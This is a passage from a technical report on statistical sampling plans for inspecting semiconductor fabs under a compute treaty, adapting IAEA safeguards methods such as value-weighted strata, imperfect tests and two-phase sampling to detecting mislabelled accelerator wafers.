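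Stratum D contains chips from mature nodes. Nvidia's M40, a 28-nanometre processor from 2015 sold for training neural networks, performs about 7 trillion operations a second. Eighty good dies like it would give a wafer a capacity of 560 trillion operations a second, or a weight of about 0.02. A new 28-nanometre design could probably do better, because the M40 had no matrix-multiply units. A weight of 0.02 would also be far too low for a 12-nanometre flow, because fifty working dies like the V100, at 125 trillion operations a second each, would give a wafer a weight of almost 0.2. Inspectors would need to put any such flow in a separate stratum or raise the weight for all of D.

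These calculations use peak speed alone. A treaty body might also consider memory bandwidth and electricity consumption, which both make old chips less useful in large clusters. It would have to revise the weights whenever a better reference chip appeared. Yield is the most uncertain figure, since it changes as a process matures and the operator has a reason to understate it. Test records on the fab's declared products would give inspectors some idea of the yield it could achieve.

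The weights also assume that each wafer really went through its stratum's process flow. A leading-edge wafer falsely recorded in stratum D would still get a weight of 1.

### The invented fab under three allocations

With weights of 1, 1, 0.4 and 0.02, a G of 200, a β of 0.1 and a perfect test, the formula gives samples of 58, 172, 46 and 5. These add up to the same 281 inspections as before.

| Stratum | Weight (v) | Mislabelled wafers needed for G | Value-weighted sample | Detection | Proportional sample | Detection | Neyman sample | Detection |
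|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 200 | 58 | 91% | 28 | 68% | 86 | 97% |
| B | 1 | 200 | 172 | 90% | 84 | 68% | 131 | 83% |
| C | 0.4 | 500 | 46 | 91% | 56 | 94% | 39 | 87% |
| D | 0.02 | 10,000 | 5 | 97% | 112 | Over 99% | 25 | Over 99% |

Each detection figure is the chance of finding at least one mislabelled wafer if the violator hides all of G in that stratum. A violator that knew the plan would choose the stratum with the lowest figure in the column. Proportional allocation guarantees only a 68 per cent chance of detection, because it assigns 112 inspections to stratum D, where a violator would have to mislabel half the wafers to reach G. Guaranteeing 90 per cent with equal sampling fractions would take about 573 inspections, or twice as many.

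Neyman allocation, which depends on guessed rates of mislabelling, does better here than proportional allocation and guarantees 83 per cent. This is partly luck, because the guessed rates happened to be high in A and B, where hidden wafers are also worth the most. Other guesses could have left A or B almost unprotected.

Five inspections are enough in D, because five wafers drawn at random have only a 1 in 32 chance of missing a violation that affects half the stratum. The formula overstates the number needed here because it treats the mislabelled wafers as a small part of the stratum. An exact calculation gives four inspections in D and one fewer in each of the other strata, for a total of 277.

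*Applications of Inspection Games* summarises research on strata in arms control, which found that inspectors have to put more effort where illegal actions are more profitable, and that illegal actions concentrate there too. The second finding holds even though the plan makes every stratum equally risky and so gives a violator no reason to prefer one. If a violator avoided stratum B, inspectors could safely take fewer wafers from it, so the plan is stable only if the violator's choices also leave inspectors with no reason to change. In the invented fab, this means the violator hides the wafers in A, B, C and D with probabilities of about 20, 61, 16 and 2 per cent, close to the strata's shares of the 281 inspections.

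### Tests that miss some mislabelled wafers

A weaker test requires a larger sample. Server and network chips look more like accelerators than phone processors do. Suppose, then, that the test used in stratum A recognises only half of the mislabelled wafers. If inspectors still took 58 wafers from A, their chance of finding at least one of 200 hidden there would fall to about 69 per cent. The formula therefore doubles the sample in A to 115. If inspectors can test only 281 wafers in total, they can reduce the samples from the other strata to make room for this increase and still guarantee about an 85 per cent chance of detection in every stratum.

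This works only if the test fails on some wafers and succeeds on others. Many real tests either detect a type of falsification every time or never detect it. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) describes three instruments of this kind for checking used reactor fuel under water. Each fuel assembly contains many thin rods called pins, and a diverter can remove some or all of them.

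| Instrument | Smallest removal it recognises | Time per assembly for an experienced inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Simple light viewer | All the pins | 3 seconds |
| Digital light viewer | 30 per cent of the pins | 1 minute |
| Gamma-ray scanner | A single pin | 7 minutes |

A diverter can defeat the simple viewer by leaving one pin in each assembly. To defeat the digital viewer as well, it must remove fewer pins from each assembly and so tamper with more assemblies. In one of Krieger and colleagues' examples, a pond contains 2,500 assemblies with 96 pins each. The diverter can get 8 kilograms of plutonium by emptying four assemblies or by taking one pin from each of 384. To have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the diversion either way, inspectors need 172 checks with the simple viewer, 543 with the digital viewer and 379 with the scanner. These checks would take about 53 hours, which Krieger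 and colleagues consider unrealistic.

Doing many quick checks does not make up for doing too few good ones. When inspectors scanned only 20 assemblies in a pond of 2,000 and used the simple viewer on the other 1,980, the detection probability was about 3 per cent. A medium-quality test can greatly reduce the number of scans required, though. In another example, replacing the simple viewer with the digital one cut that number from 1,072 to 560.

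A fab could try something similar by printing accelerators on only part of each wafer and phone processors on the rest, so that a glance at one corner might miss the accelerators. Each wafer would yield fewer accelerators, so the fab would have to mislabel more wafers, and a moderately careful test of a wafer's whole surface would reveal the accelerators. Inspectors could divide each stratum's sample among tests in the same way, quickly measuring the dies on many wafers and fully comparing the circuits on a few.

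### When proportional allocation is best

When every item is worth the same to a violator, the formula gives every stratum the same sampling fraction, and this proportional allocation gives the best guarantee. *Sample size for inspection intended to manage risk within mixed consignments* (Lane, Cannon and colleagues, 2019) proves this for border inspections of imported plants. One shipment may contain several products or fruit from several growers, and an international standard implies that inspectors should take a full-sized sample from each. Lane and colleagues argue that one such sample is enough for the whole shipment if inspectors divide the sample in proportion to the number of items of each kind.

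In their example, inspectors want a 95 per cent chance of finding contamination if 0.5 per cent of all the items are contaminated. They need to sample 598 items and round this up to 600. A shipment consists of 20,000 items of one kind and 10,000 of another, so they take 400 from the first and 200 from the second. Their chance of finding contamination is then at least 95 per cent, however the 150 contaminated items are divided between the two kinds. With samples of 395 and 205, or 405 and 195, it is slightly below 95 per cent for some divisions. With an equal split of 300 and 300, it would fall to about 90 per cent if all the contaminated items were of the first kind.

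The proof uses the same reasoning as the IAEA's game. Lane and colleagues find the distribution of contaminated items across groups that is hardest for the inspector to detect. Under proportional sampling, that distribution has the same contamination rate in every group. For imperfect tests, they divide each group's size by its identification probability before allocating the sample, which agrees with the e_h in the value-weighted formula.

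Strata A and B have equal weights, so value-weighted allocation divides the sample between them in proportion to their size, and B, which is three times as large as A, gets three times the sample. Proportional allocation would be the right choice for the whole fab if all its wafers came from a single node. It fails in the invented fab because stratum D accounts for 40 per cent of the wafers but less than 2 per cent of the value.

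Lane and colleagues require the whole shipment to fail if inspectors find contamination in one group, because the samples from the other groups are too small to clear them separately. Treaty negotiators might find the same condition uncomfortable. If inspectors found a mislabelled wafer in stratum B, the fab would fail its inspection, and the operator could not argue that the 58 clean wafers from stratum A had cleared that stratum.

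### Taking more wafers from suspect strata

Inspectors will sometimes suspect one stratum more than the others. Scher and Thiergart include interviews with employees among the methods for inspecting fabs, and an engineer might hint that something is wrong with the server chips. Suppose inspectors respond by taking 150 wafers from A and only 80 from B, and leave C and D alone. They would be almost certain to catch 200 mislabelled wafers in A. But if the wafers were in B, their chance would be about 66 per cent, slightly lower than proportional allocation guarantees.

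If the wafers must be in either A or B, the new plan beats the value-weighted one only when inspectors are at least 73 per cent sure they are in A. An unusual customer or a vague rumour would hardly justify that confidence, but a copy of the real mask records might.

The operator must also not know what the inspectors have learned. If it finds out before choosing where to hide the wafers, it will put them in B. It could even start a false rumour about A. Inspectors benefit most when the information arrives after the fab has handed over its list but before they draw the sample, because the operator can no longer change the labels. Aslam and colleagues note that their guarantees for elections assume a fully informed adversary, and that an auditor may do better than calculated against one who knows less.

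Secrecy is hard to maintain over many visits, because the operator can tell from a sudden increase in A which stratum inspectors suspect. If inspectors act on every tip, the operator may also work out who is talking to them.

Lane and colleagues suggest that it is safer to take extra samples from the strata that cause concern without taking fewer from the rest. In the invented fab, inspectors could keep the value-weighted samples in B, C and D and increase A from 58 to 150. This would require 92 more inspections but keep the 90 per cent guarantee. An inspectorate could reserve some inspections each month for such increases, and use them in randomly chosen strata when it had no tips, so that an increase would not reveal that it had received one.

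Research on pollution control gives some support for random targeting. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, studied schemes that divide firms into a normal group and a target group that gets more attention. The scheme that needed the fewest inspections moved firms into the target group at random. Those firms make decisions repeatedly and want to leave the target group, so the result applies more naturally to a treaty body choosing among fabs than to one visit to a single fab.

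### Spreading and concentrating effort

The value-weighted plan spreads inspections across all the strata, which is sensible if each additional inspection in a stratum helps less than the one before. *Efficient distributions of arms‐control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004) models an inspector who divides a fixed amount of effort between two parties, either of which may violate the rules. The probability of detecting a violation rises with effort. The inspector should spread the effort over both parties in a fixed way if the returns diminish (a concave curve), but should choose one party at random and concentrate on it if the returns increase (a convex curve).

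Random sampling of wafers has diminishing returns. The first 58 inspections in stratum A give a 91 per cent chance of detecting G, and the next 58 can add at most 9 percentage points. Inspectors should therefore spread their sample across strata.

Some tests have increasing returns, at least at first. Suppose reconstructing a chip's circuits layer by layer takes a laboratory a month, and the first two weeks reveal only the wiring. A laboratory that spent two weeks on a chip from A and two on a chip from B might learn nothing useful about either. It would do better to pick one of the two at random and spend the whole month on it. The choice has to be random because an operator that knew which stratum the laboratory would examine could hide something in the other.

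Avenhaus and Kilgour also warn that restricting in advance how an inspector may distribute effort can be very inefficient. A treaty would impose such a restriction if it required the same sampling fraction for every product. In the invented fab, this requirement would double the number of inspections needed for a 90 per cent guarantee, even though it might look fair to the negotiators.

### Errors in the weights

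The guarantee is only as good as the value weights. If the true weight of a stratum is higher than inspectors assumed, a violator needs fewer wafers from it, and the detection probability there falls to about

1 − β^(assumed weight ÷ true weight)

In stratum C, inspectors assumed 40 good dies per wafer with the performance of an A100. Suppose the fab can actually get 50 usable dies, by switching off the defective parts of some, and has a newer design that performs 400 trillion operations a second. The true weight would be about 0.6, so the violator would need only 334 wafers instead of 500, and the detection probability in C would fall from about 90 to about 78 per cent.

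An error in stratum D could be much worse. If the stratum contained a 12-nanometre flow with a weight of 0.2, a violator could get G from 1,000 wafers. The five inspections would have only about a 23 per cent chance of finding any of those wafers.

Setting a weight too high is less serious than setting it too low. It wastes some inspections but keeps detection in that stratum above the target. Raising C's weight from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 23 inspections, and raising D's from 0.02 to 0.2 adds 41. Both changes together bring the plan to 345 inspections, still far fewer than the 573 for proportional allocation. Inspectors who are unsure of a weight should choose a figure near the top of the plausible range.

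Errors in the declared number of wafers matter less. Lane and colleagues calculate that if the size of each group could be wrong by 10 per cent in either direction, inspectors need about 20 per cent more samples. For the original plan, that would mean about 56 extra wafers.

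## How finely to divide: mixed strata and violations split between strata

A value weight is one number for a whole stratum, so it is accurate only if the wafers in the stratum are alike. If inspectors draw the strata too broadly, a violator can use the most valuable wafers in each. If they plan each stratum on its own, they can miss a violation split between several strata. Either mistake makes their detection probability lower than they think.

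### Strata that mix unlike wafers

The IAEA's sample-size formula assumes that every item in a stratum contains the same amount of nuclear material. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, point out that this is usually untrue to some extent, and they work out how inspectors might adjust their samples to account for differences between items. They start with the simplest case, in which item weights cluster tightly around a few values, then treat more widely scattered weights. A fab's output resembles the simplest case, because value weights depend mostly on the process node and a fab runs only a few nodes.

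Suppose inspectors merge strata A, B and C of the invented fab, which contain the leading-edge and 7-nanometre-class chips. The merged stratum has 30,000 wafers, of which 20,000 have a weight of 1 and 10,000 a weight of 0.4, so the average weight is 0.8. For a goal quantity of 200 full-value wafers and a 90 per cent detection probability, the formula gives a sample of 275. The three separate strata required a total of 276, so merging them appears to have no disadvantage.

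But a violator doesn't have to hide average wafers. It can mislabel 200 leading-edge wafers, and a sample of 275 from 30,000 has only about an 84 per cent chance of including at least one of them. When inspectors plan with the average weight, the detection probability for the best hiding place in a mixed stratum is about

1 − β^(average weight ÷ highest weight)

where β is the accepted chance of missing a violation, here 0.1.

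| Strata used | Inspections | Detection at the best hiding place |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 281 | 90% |
| A and B merged, C, D | 280 | 90% |
| A, B and C merged, D | 280 | 84% |
| All four merged | 281 | 68% |

Merging A and B does no harm, because their wafers have the same weight and the table assumes a perfect test for both. Merging all four strata is the same as using the simple random sample. Inspectors could restore the 90 per cent guarantee in the merged stratum of A, B and C by treating every wafer as if it had a weight of 1, but this would take 344 inspections instead of 276.

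Items can also vary within a sensibly drawn stratum. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) treats the mass of each nuclear item as random and assumes that the operator empties as few items as possible to collect a significant quantity. The number of falsified items then varies, and so does the sample size inspectors need. The paper therefore calculates the expected sample size and the expected chance of selecting a falsified item.

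In a fab, the equivalent variation is in the number of good dies per wafer. If accelerator wafers average 40 good dies with a standard deviation of 4, as in the earlier example of an established design, the total on 200 of them has a standard deviation of about 57 dies. That is less than two wafers' worth, so chance variation hardly matters. Variation matters more if the fab can choose which wafers to relabel. Suppose it openly makes 3,000 such wafers, tests them all and relabels only the best as phone processors. If the number of good dies per wafer follows a normal distribution, the fab needs only about 167 of its best wafers to get as many good dies as 200 average ones would give, and the chance of catching it falls from 90 to about 85 per cent. Inspectors could guard against this by basing the weight on the fab's best wafers rather than its average ones.

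### When splitting a violation makes no difference

Under the IAEA formula, the detection probability depends only on the total amount falsified, not on how the violator distributes it among the strata, which makes planning much easier. *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification* (Sanborn, 1981) describes this as a valuable characteristic. If the violator hides an amount M_h in stratum h, inspectors miss it with probability β^(M_h/G). The exponents add up to one however the violator divides G, so the probability of missing the falsification in every stratum is always β.

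In one of the IAEA manual's fuel plant examples, the diverter takes 600 kilograms of uranium from each of the two largest strata and the remaining 300 kilograms of the goal amount from three smaller ones. No single stratum's sample has more than about a 70 per cent chance of containing a false item, but the chance that at least one sample does is still slightly over the planned 95 per cent.

This works only if inspectors plan every stratum to the same β. The manual considers a diverter who hides 60 per cent of the goal amount. If β is 5 per cent in every stratum, the detection probability is 83 per cent. If inspectors have let β rise to 50 per cent in one stratum, and that stratum is large enough to hold everything the diverter wants to hide, the diverter can put it all there and reduce the detection probability to 34 per cent.

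The property also holds only if false items are equally easy to recognise whether the violator hides a lot or a little. Suppose a stratum's sample has a 90 per cent chance of catching a violator that hides all of G there. According to the formula, it would catch a violator that hides half of G there about 68 per cent of the time, and splitting G evenly between two such strata would keep the overall detection probability at 90 per cent. But if smaller falsifications are harder to recognise, each sample might catch the violator only 50 per cent of the time, and the same split would lower the overall probability to 75 per cent.

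Nuclear measurements often behave like this. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, describe the IAEA's rule for deciding that an item is false, which is that the measured amount falls more than three standard deviations below the declared amount. If the operator has removed a share q of the contents and the instrument has a relative standard deviation of δ, the identification probability is

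1 − Φ((3δ − q) ÷ ((1 − q)δ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. With a δ of 5 per cent, inspectors recognise an item that has lost 20 per cent of its contents about 89 per cent of the time. If it has lost 10 per cent, they recognise it only about 13 per cent of the time. An operator that needs less material from a stratum can take less from each item, and so has a much better chance of passing the test.

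### Searching for the worst split

Bevill and colleagues calculate how much a violator can gain by splitting. For each stratum s, they first find DP*_s(M_s), the lowest detection probability the violator can achieve while taking an amount M_s from it. This step allows the violator to choose between taking a lot from a few items and a little from many. The aggregate detection probability is the chance that inspectors discover the diversion in at least one stratum:

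ADP = 1 − (1 − DP*_1(M_1)) × (1 − DP*_2(M_2)) × … × (1 − DP*_S(M_S))

They then find the amounts to take from each stratum that minimize ADP, when the total must reach one significant quantity and no stratum can supply more than it contains. This minimum cannot exceed the detection probability of the weakest single stratum, because taking the whole quantity from that stratum is one of the options.

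Ordinary optimisation software can get stuck on a split that is only slightly better than nearby ones, because the curves for each stratum have jumps and kinks. Bevill and colleagues therefore try a grid of possible amounts for each stratum. A full search checks every combination, so its running time grows exponentially with the number of strata.

Their faster method, a dynamic program, combines the strata two at a time. It lists every pair of amounts that could be diverted from the first two strata, with each pair's total and combined detection probability. It then discards any pair if another yields at least as much material with no greater risk of detection. This is safe because a diverter would prefer the better pair whatever they took from the other strata. The program treats the surviving pairs as a single stratum, combines it with the third, and continues through the rest. The running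 time grows only in proportion to the number of strata.

Their first example is a uranium enrichment plant with realistic but invented figures. It has 700 cylinders of depleted uranium, 500 of enriched uranium and 600 of natural uranium. If the operator takes a whole significant quantity from one stratum, the detection probability is lowest for natural uranium, at 13.2 per cent. The worst split lowers this to 11.2 per cent. In that split, the operator takes about 20 per cent of a significant quantity from the depleted cylinders and 80 per cent from the enriched ones, but nothing from the natural ones, even though they were the weakest stratum on their own.

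Much of this result follows from the figures for the enriched cylinders. Each contains 80 per cent of a significant quantity, so an operator that wanted a full significant quantity from this stratum would have to tamper with two. If it stops at 80 per cent, it has to falsify only one, and inspectors, who measure 44 of the 500 cylinders, have an 8.8 per cent chance of finding it. The operator takes the rest from the depleted stratum, at a 2.6 per cent risk of detection. Given the measurement errors in the example, it can take a fraction of a per cent from each of a few hundred cylinders, which is too little for even the best instrument to detect reliably.

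The full search checked 810,000 combinations in 15 seconds, and the dynamic programme found the same answer in less than 0.3 seconds.

The plutonium example is more worrying because its inspection plan looks good. Each of the four strata has a detection probability of at least 90.8 per cent for a whole significant quantity. The worst split between strata reduces this to 84.6 per cent, which raises the operator's chance of escape from about 9 to about 15 per cent. A calculation on a coarse grid left out this split and gave 90.8 per cent. Any grid can overstate the worst-case detection probability, because the worst split may fall between the amounts on the grid. Bevill and colleagues don't yet know how fine a grid inspectors need in practice.

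Simulation is another way to get the probabilities, and it avoids listing every possible combination of false items and instruments. Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model*, simulate the random choice of items and the measurements in batches of 2,000 trials until the standard error is below a chosen limit. They then combine the strata with the same aggregate formula. Annadevula and Aghara (2022), in *Extension of stratum level stochastic model to compute facility level detection probability*, develop algorithms that calculate the probability for a whole facility without first producing a curve for each stratum.

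### Wafers that carry only some accelerators

A fab would gain little from the trick with the enriched cylinder, because a single wafer is only 1/200 of the goal quantity. Partial falsification is a more realistic concern. Annadevula and colleagues simulate it in the pond of 2,500 spent fuel assemblies that Krieger and colleagues used, with inspectors checking 10 assemblies with the simple viewer, 65 with the digital viewer and 25 with the scanner. With the detection thresholds from that earlier work, inspectors have about a 15 per cent chance of catching a diverter who empties four assemblies. They have about a 13 per cent chance if the diverter removes 28 of the 96 pins from each of 14 assemblies, which is just below the digital viewer's threshold of 30 per cent. The chance rises to about 85 per cent if the diverter removes two pins from each of 192 assemblies, because the scanner detects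 even one missing pin.

The fab's counterpart is a wafer with accelerators on only part of its surface, which the fab can make by changing masks partway through. Mixed wafers are not suspicious in themselves, since foundries often put several customers' prototypes on one wafer to share the cost of masks.

Suppose the fab prints accelerators at 11 of the 60 positions on each wafer and puts all these wafers in stratum B. It then needs about 1,090 wafers to hide as many accelerators as 200 full wafers would carry. If the inspectors' quick test flags a wafer only when at least a fifth of its positions look wrong, all 172 wafers in their sample will pass, and the chance of detection will be zero instead of the 90 per cent the formula gives.

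Inspectors can restore the guarantee by choosing one position at random on each sampled wafer and comparing the circuits there closely with the declared design. A mixed wafer then has an 11 in 60 chance of failing the test once inspectors have drawn it. There are also 60/11 times as many mislabelled wafers, so the two effects cancel and the detection probability is again about 90 per cent. The same holds for any share q of accelerators, because the violator needs 1/q times as many wafers and each one fails with probability q. If inspectors check several random positions on each wafer, a violator who partly fills wafers is more likely to be caught than one who fills whole wafers. With five positions checked and accelerators filling a fifth of each wafer, the detection probability is over 99.9 per cent.

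The position has to be random. If inspectors always looked at the centre of the wafer, the fab would print phone processors there.

If the close comparison is slow, inspectors may want to do it on only a few wafers. If they compare 20 of the 172, they have only about a 23 per cent chance of catching a fab that stays below the quick test's threshold. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, gives a systematic method for such cases. Inspectors start with a large sample and a coarse test, find the size of falsification that the coarse test leaves most likely to escape, and use it to set the size of a smaller sample for a more accurate test. They can add a third level for falsifications too small for either test. Sanborn's *Attributes Mode Sampling Schemes for International Material Accountancy Verification* proves that two-level schemes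 can guarantee a chosen detection probability, sometimes with considerably smaller samples than earlier methods required.

The IAEA manual takes a simpler and more cautious approach. It assumes that the coarse test always detects discrepancies above a certain size, typically four standard deviations, and never detects smaller ones. It then calculates a separate sample for the accurate test at the same β. With both samples, the detection probability again depends only on the total, however the violator divides it among strata and between large and medium falsifications. Treaty inspectors could plan for mixed wafers in the same way, by ensuring that hiding one full-value wafer's worth of accelerators carries at least the same risk of detection however much of each wafer they fill. The inspectors would then not need to search for the worst split.

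### The cost of too many strata

Although mixing unlike wafers is harmful, making every product a separate stratum brings almost no gain in detection when the wafers have the same weight and undergo the same test. If inspectors examine 1.1 per cent of these wafers, each mislabelled wafer has a 1.1 per cent chance of being in the sample whether there is one stratum or fifty.

Small strata also waste inspections, because the IAEA manual rounds every sample size up to a whole number. In the earlier example of a fab with 300 products, 280 small products shared 10,000 wafers, or about 36 each. If they were all leading-edge products, each would need 0.41 of an inspection as its own stratum, which rounds up to one. Inspectors would make 280 inspections, while a single stratum of all 10,000 wafers would need only 115. For its more accurate measurements, the manual recommends at least about three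 per stratum because one comparison provides little information, and that would bring the total to 840.

The formula's approximation adds to the waste. An excess of up to three items is minor in a stratum that needs 172 inspections but may be most of the sample in one that needs four. Krieger and Burr suggest that their exact calculation is worth using where samples are expensive.

Inspectors sampling from a shared stratum are still likely to see a rare product's wafers within a year. At a sampling fraction of 1.145 per cent, a product with 36 wafers a month has about a 34 per cent chance of at least one inspection in a given month and a 99 per cent chance over a year. A violator also could not hide much in such a product, because hiding 200 wafers would take the entire monthly output of five such products and more than half of a sixth.

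A treaty body that wanted to keep many small strata for other reasons could choose a stratum at random for each inspection instead of giving each stratum a fixed quota. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), a paper on auditing dataset labels, does this with 300 strata, one for each combination of submitted label and camera station. The chance of choosing a stratum is a weighted mixture of three terms. One is proportional to the stratum's size and has a weight of 0.4, and the other two favour strata where the audit has so far found larger or more variable errors. Every stratum that still contains items has some chance of selection, as the paper's statistical guarantee requires. Treaty inspectors would do better to set the probabilities by value, since a violator can try to keep past errors out of the strata it intends to use.

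### Choosing boundaries and merging groups

Financial auditors face a similar question when they divide invoices by size. *Choosing the Strata When Auditing* (Gunning and Horgan, 2007) reviews several ways to set the boundaries. The most common method sorts the invoices into many narrow classes, then joins neighbouring classes into strata so that the square roots of the class frequencies add up to about the same total in each stratum. The result depends on how many classes the auditor starts with. Some other methods improve the boundaries step by step but may never converge.

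Gunning and Horgan propose boundaries that increase by a constant ratio. With L strata, the ratio is

r = (largest value ÷ smallest value)^(1/L)

They apply this to 3,369 debts owed to an Irish company, ranging from €40 to €28,000. For three strata the ratio is 8.88, which puts the boundaries at €355 and about €3,150. The standard deviation is about 70 per cent of the mean in each stratum, a sign that the boundaries are close to the best possible for estimating a total.

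A constant ratio also has some appeal for detection, because the loss in a mixed stratum depends on the ratio of the average weight to the highest. But it would work badly in the invented fab, where the weights range from 0.02 to 1. With four strata, the highest boundary would be at 0.38, so stratum C, with a weight of 0.4, would still be grouped with A and B, and the two middle strata would be empty. Fab weights come in clusters with gaps between them, so inspectors can put the boundaries in the gaps.

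The auditors in the Irish example do not inspect debts below €40. A fab inspectorate could leave out a stratum only if all its wafers together were worth much less than the goal quantity. It could not leave out stratum D, because that stratum's 20,000 wafers, at a weight of 0.02 each, are together worth 400 full-value wafers, or twice the goal quantity.

An additional stratum sometimes saves many inspections. Suppose 2,000 of the 20,000 wafers in D come from a 12-nanometre flow with a weight of 0.2. If inspectors keep D as one stratum and apply the higher weight to all of it, they need 46 inspections. If they make the 12-nanometre wafers a separate stratum, they need ten, with five there and five in the rest of D.

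Gunning and Horgan cite a model by the statistician William Cochran that suggests little benefit from more than six strata. Cochran's model is about the precision of estimates rather than detecting violations, but a similar number seems reasonable for a fab, which runs only a few families of processes.

A workable rule is to merge two groups of wafers if they have similar value weights, undergo the same test and need the same tool set. Bevill and colleagues describe the IAEA's aim similarly, as grouping items that contain similar amounts of material and can be measured in similar ways. Weights within about 10 per cent of each other are similar enough, because using the higher one for the whole stratum increases its sample by at most about 10 per cent.

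Wafers in a stratum need a common test because the chance of detecting a violation could otherwise depend on which wafers were mislabelled. If inspectors merged A and B, and their test recognised every mislabelled wafer from B but only half of those from A, a sample of 229 would give a 90 per cent chance of detection in B but only 68 per cent in A. Requiring the same tool set also lets inspectors compare a stratum's declared size with the capacity of the scanners that made it, which would be difficult if the stratum mixed wafers made with and without EUV.

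### What a clean sample proves

Inspectors will usually find no mislabelled wafers, and the treaty body will want to know what it can conclude from that. Inspectors can answer with an upper bound on the hidden value. For any hidden value H, they can find the split of H between strata that would have been most likely to escape their sample, and calculate its chance of escaping. For 90 per cent confidence, the bound is the largest H for which that chance is at least 10 per cent.

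When the sample is clean, the violator's most favourable split is easy to find, as long as recognising a wafer does not depend on how much the violator hides. The violator puts everything in the stratum with the lowest risk of discovery per unit of value, and uses the next lowest as well if the first is too small. The value-weighted plan makes this risk almost equal in every stratum, so the 281 clean wafers limit the hidden value to about 200 full-value wafers with 90 per cent confidence, or about 260 with 95 per cent. Adding separate bounds for the four strata would give about 740, which is far too pessimistic.

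Ninety per cent confidence means that if the fab had hidden that much, inspectors would have found something at least 90 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the fab is 90 per cent likely to be honest, because that probability also depends on what inspectors believed beforehand. If they had thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the fab had hidden 200 full-value wafers and an 80 per cent chance that it had hidden none, a clean sample would reduce the chance of hidden wafers to about 2.4 per cent.

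Once a sample contains some mislabelled wafers, or the tests have thresholds, the worst split is harder to find. There are about 60,000 trillion ways to distribute 300 mislabelled wafers among ten strata, so inspectors would need a shortcut such as the dynamic programme. Election auditors have also had to handle different tests in different strata. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018) lets them use a different test statistic in each stratum, so they can combine ballots from places with different voting technology. In a fab, a weaker test in one stratum loosens the bound for the whole plan. If the test in A recognised only half of the mislabelled wafers, 58 wafers from A could all test clean while almost 400 mislabelled ones remained hidden there.

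Treating the combined sample as a simple random sample of the whole fab gives misleading limits. If all 281 wafers sampled from the fab's 50,000 are clean, the usual calculation gives 90 per cent confidence that the fab has mislabelled no more than about 408 wafers. But only five of the 281 came from D, and five clean wafers are compatible with about 7,400 mislabelled ones in a stratum of 20,000. The pooled figure is therefore much too low as a limit on the number of mislabelled wafers, and too high as a limit on hidden value, because those 7,400 wafers would be worth only about 148 full-value ones.

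Pooling can also make a lopsided plan look safe. Suppose inspectors act on a rumour, take 150 wafers from A and 80 from B, and find them all clean. A pooled calculation treats these as 230 wafers from 20,000 and gives an upper limit of 199 hidden wafers across A and B. But the fab could have hidden about 430 in B and still had a 10 per cent chance of escaping detection, since inspectors examined only 80 of the 15,000 wafers there.

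The pooled calculation is safe when every stratum has the same sampling fraction, f. A violator that hides d wafers then escapes with a probability of at most (1 − f)^d, wherever it puts them. *Conservative statistical post-election audits* similarly shows that auditors who draw precincts separately in each county can calculate as if they had sampled with replacement from all the precincts together, and the result errs on the side of caution. Inspectors could therefore pool their clean wafers from A and B under the value-weighted plan, which samples both at almost the same rate, but they could not add those from C and D.

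## When wafers are placed in the wrong stratum

Each allocation so far has assumed that a wafer belongs to the stratum in which the fab declares it. The value-weighted plan depends heavily on this assumption because it samples so few wafers from strata with low value weights. Stratum D, the 20,000 mature wafers, gets only five inspections, on the assumption that a violator would have to mislabel 10,000 of them to reach the goal quantity. But 200 leading-edge accelerator wafers falsely declared as mature chips would also reach it. Five inspections have about a 5 per cent chance of including one of those wafers, while the plan is supposed to guarantee a 90 per cent chance. If the fab declared them in stratum C, the 7-nanometre-class chips, the chance would be about 60 per cent.

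Survey statisticians call a unit recorded in the wrong stratum a stratum jumper, a term that *Estimation of Domain Means from Business Surveys* (2021) applies to misclassified businesses. Such errors don't always spoil a survey. In *Survey design and analysis considerations when utilizing misclassified sampling strata*, Mitani, Mercaldo and colleagues (2021) simulated a patient survey that took extra people from small ethnic groups, using hospital records that were often wrong. Nearly a quarter of the real respondents recorded as Asian described themselves differently. Taking extra people from that group still cut the standard error of its estimate from 0.82 to 0.21. When the errors were related to people's answers, however, the results stayed valid only if the analysis weighted each person according to their chance of selection.

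At a dishonest fab, the misplaced wafers are the ones carrying the accelerators that inspectors are looking for. Weighting cannot correct for this if the sample contains none of these wafers.

### A large cheap sample and a small thorough one

The main remedy is two-phase sampling. According to *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021), Neyman introduced it in 1938 for surveys in which the variable of interest is expensive to measure but a related one is cheap. Statisticians measure the cheap variable on a large first sample, use it to form strata, and measure the expensive variable on a smaller sample drawn from those strata. In *Some Stratified Sampling Plans in Replicated Designs* (1959), W. Edwards Deming describes a version in which the statistician classifies only a preliminary sample, then thins each stratum in the ratios of the Neyman allocation.

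In a fab, the process node is the variable that is easy to check. A leading-edge wafer has a value weight of 1 whichever stratum the fab declares it in, so inspectors need to check the node of enough wafers in every stratum to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one if 200 are misplaced there. The required fraction is 1 − 0.1^(1/200), or about 1.145 per cent, which is 229 wafers in D and 115 in C. Strata A and B need no extra checks because inspectors already examine at least that fraction of their wafers in full.

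Inspectors then fully examine every wafer that fails the node check, plus five passing wafers from D and 46 passing wafers from C. If the node check is reliable, those small samples are again large enough, because the wafers they represent are worth as little as the plan assumed.

With two-phase sampling, inspectors handle about 573 wafers, as many as under a plan with equal sampling fractions, but fully examine only 281. If a node check costs a tenth as much as a full examination, the 344 checks in C and D cost about as much as 34 examinations. *CPU Simulation Using Two-Phase Stratified Sampling* (2026), which applies the method to testing processor designs, notes that reusing the first phase's measurements in later studies can also save as much work as that phase required. Inspectors could not count on this saving because each month's wafers are new.

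The first sample must be larger if the node check misses some leading-edge wafers. If the check recognises four out of five, the sample sizes rise by a quarter, to 287 in D and 144 in C.

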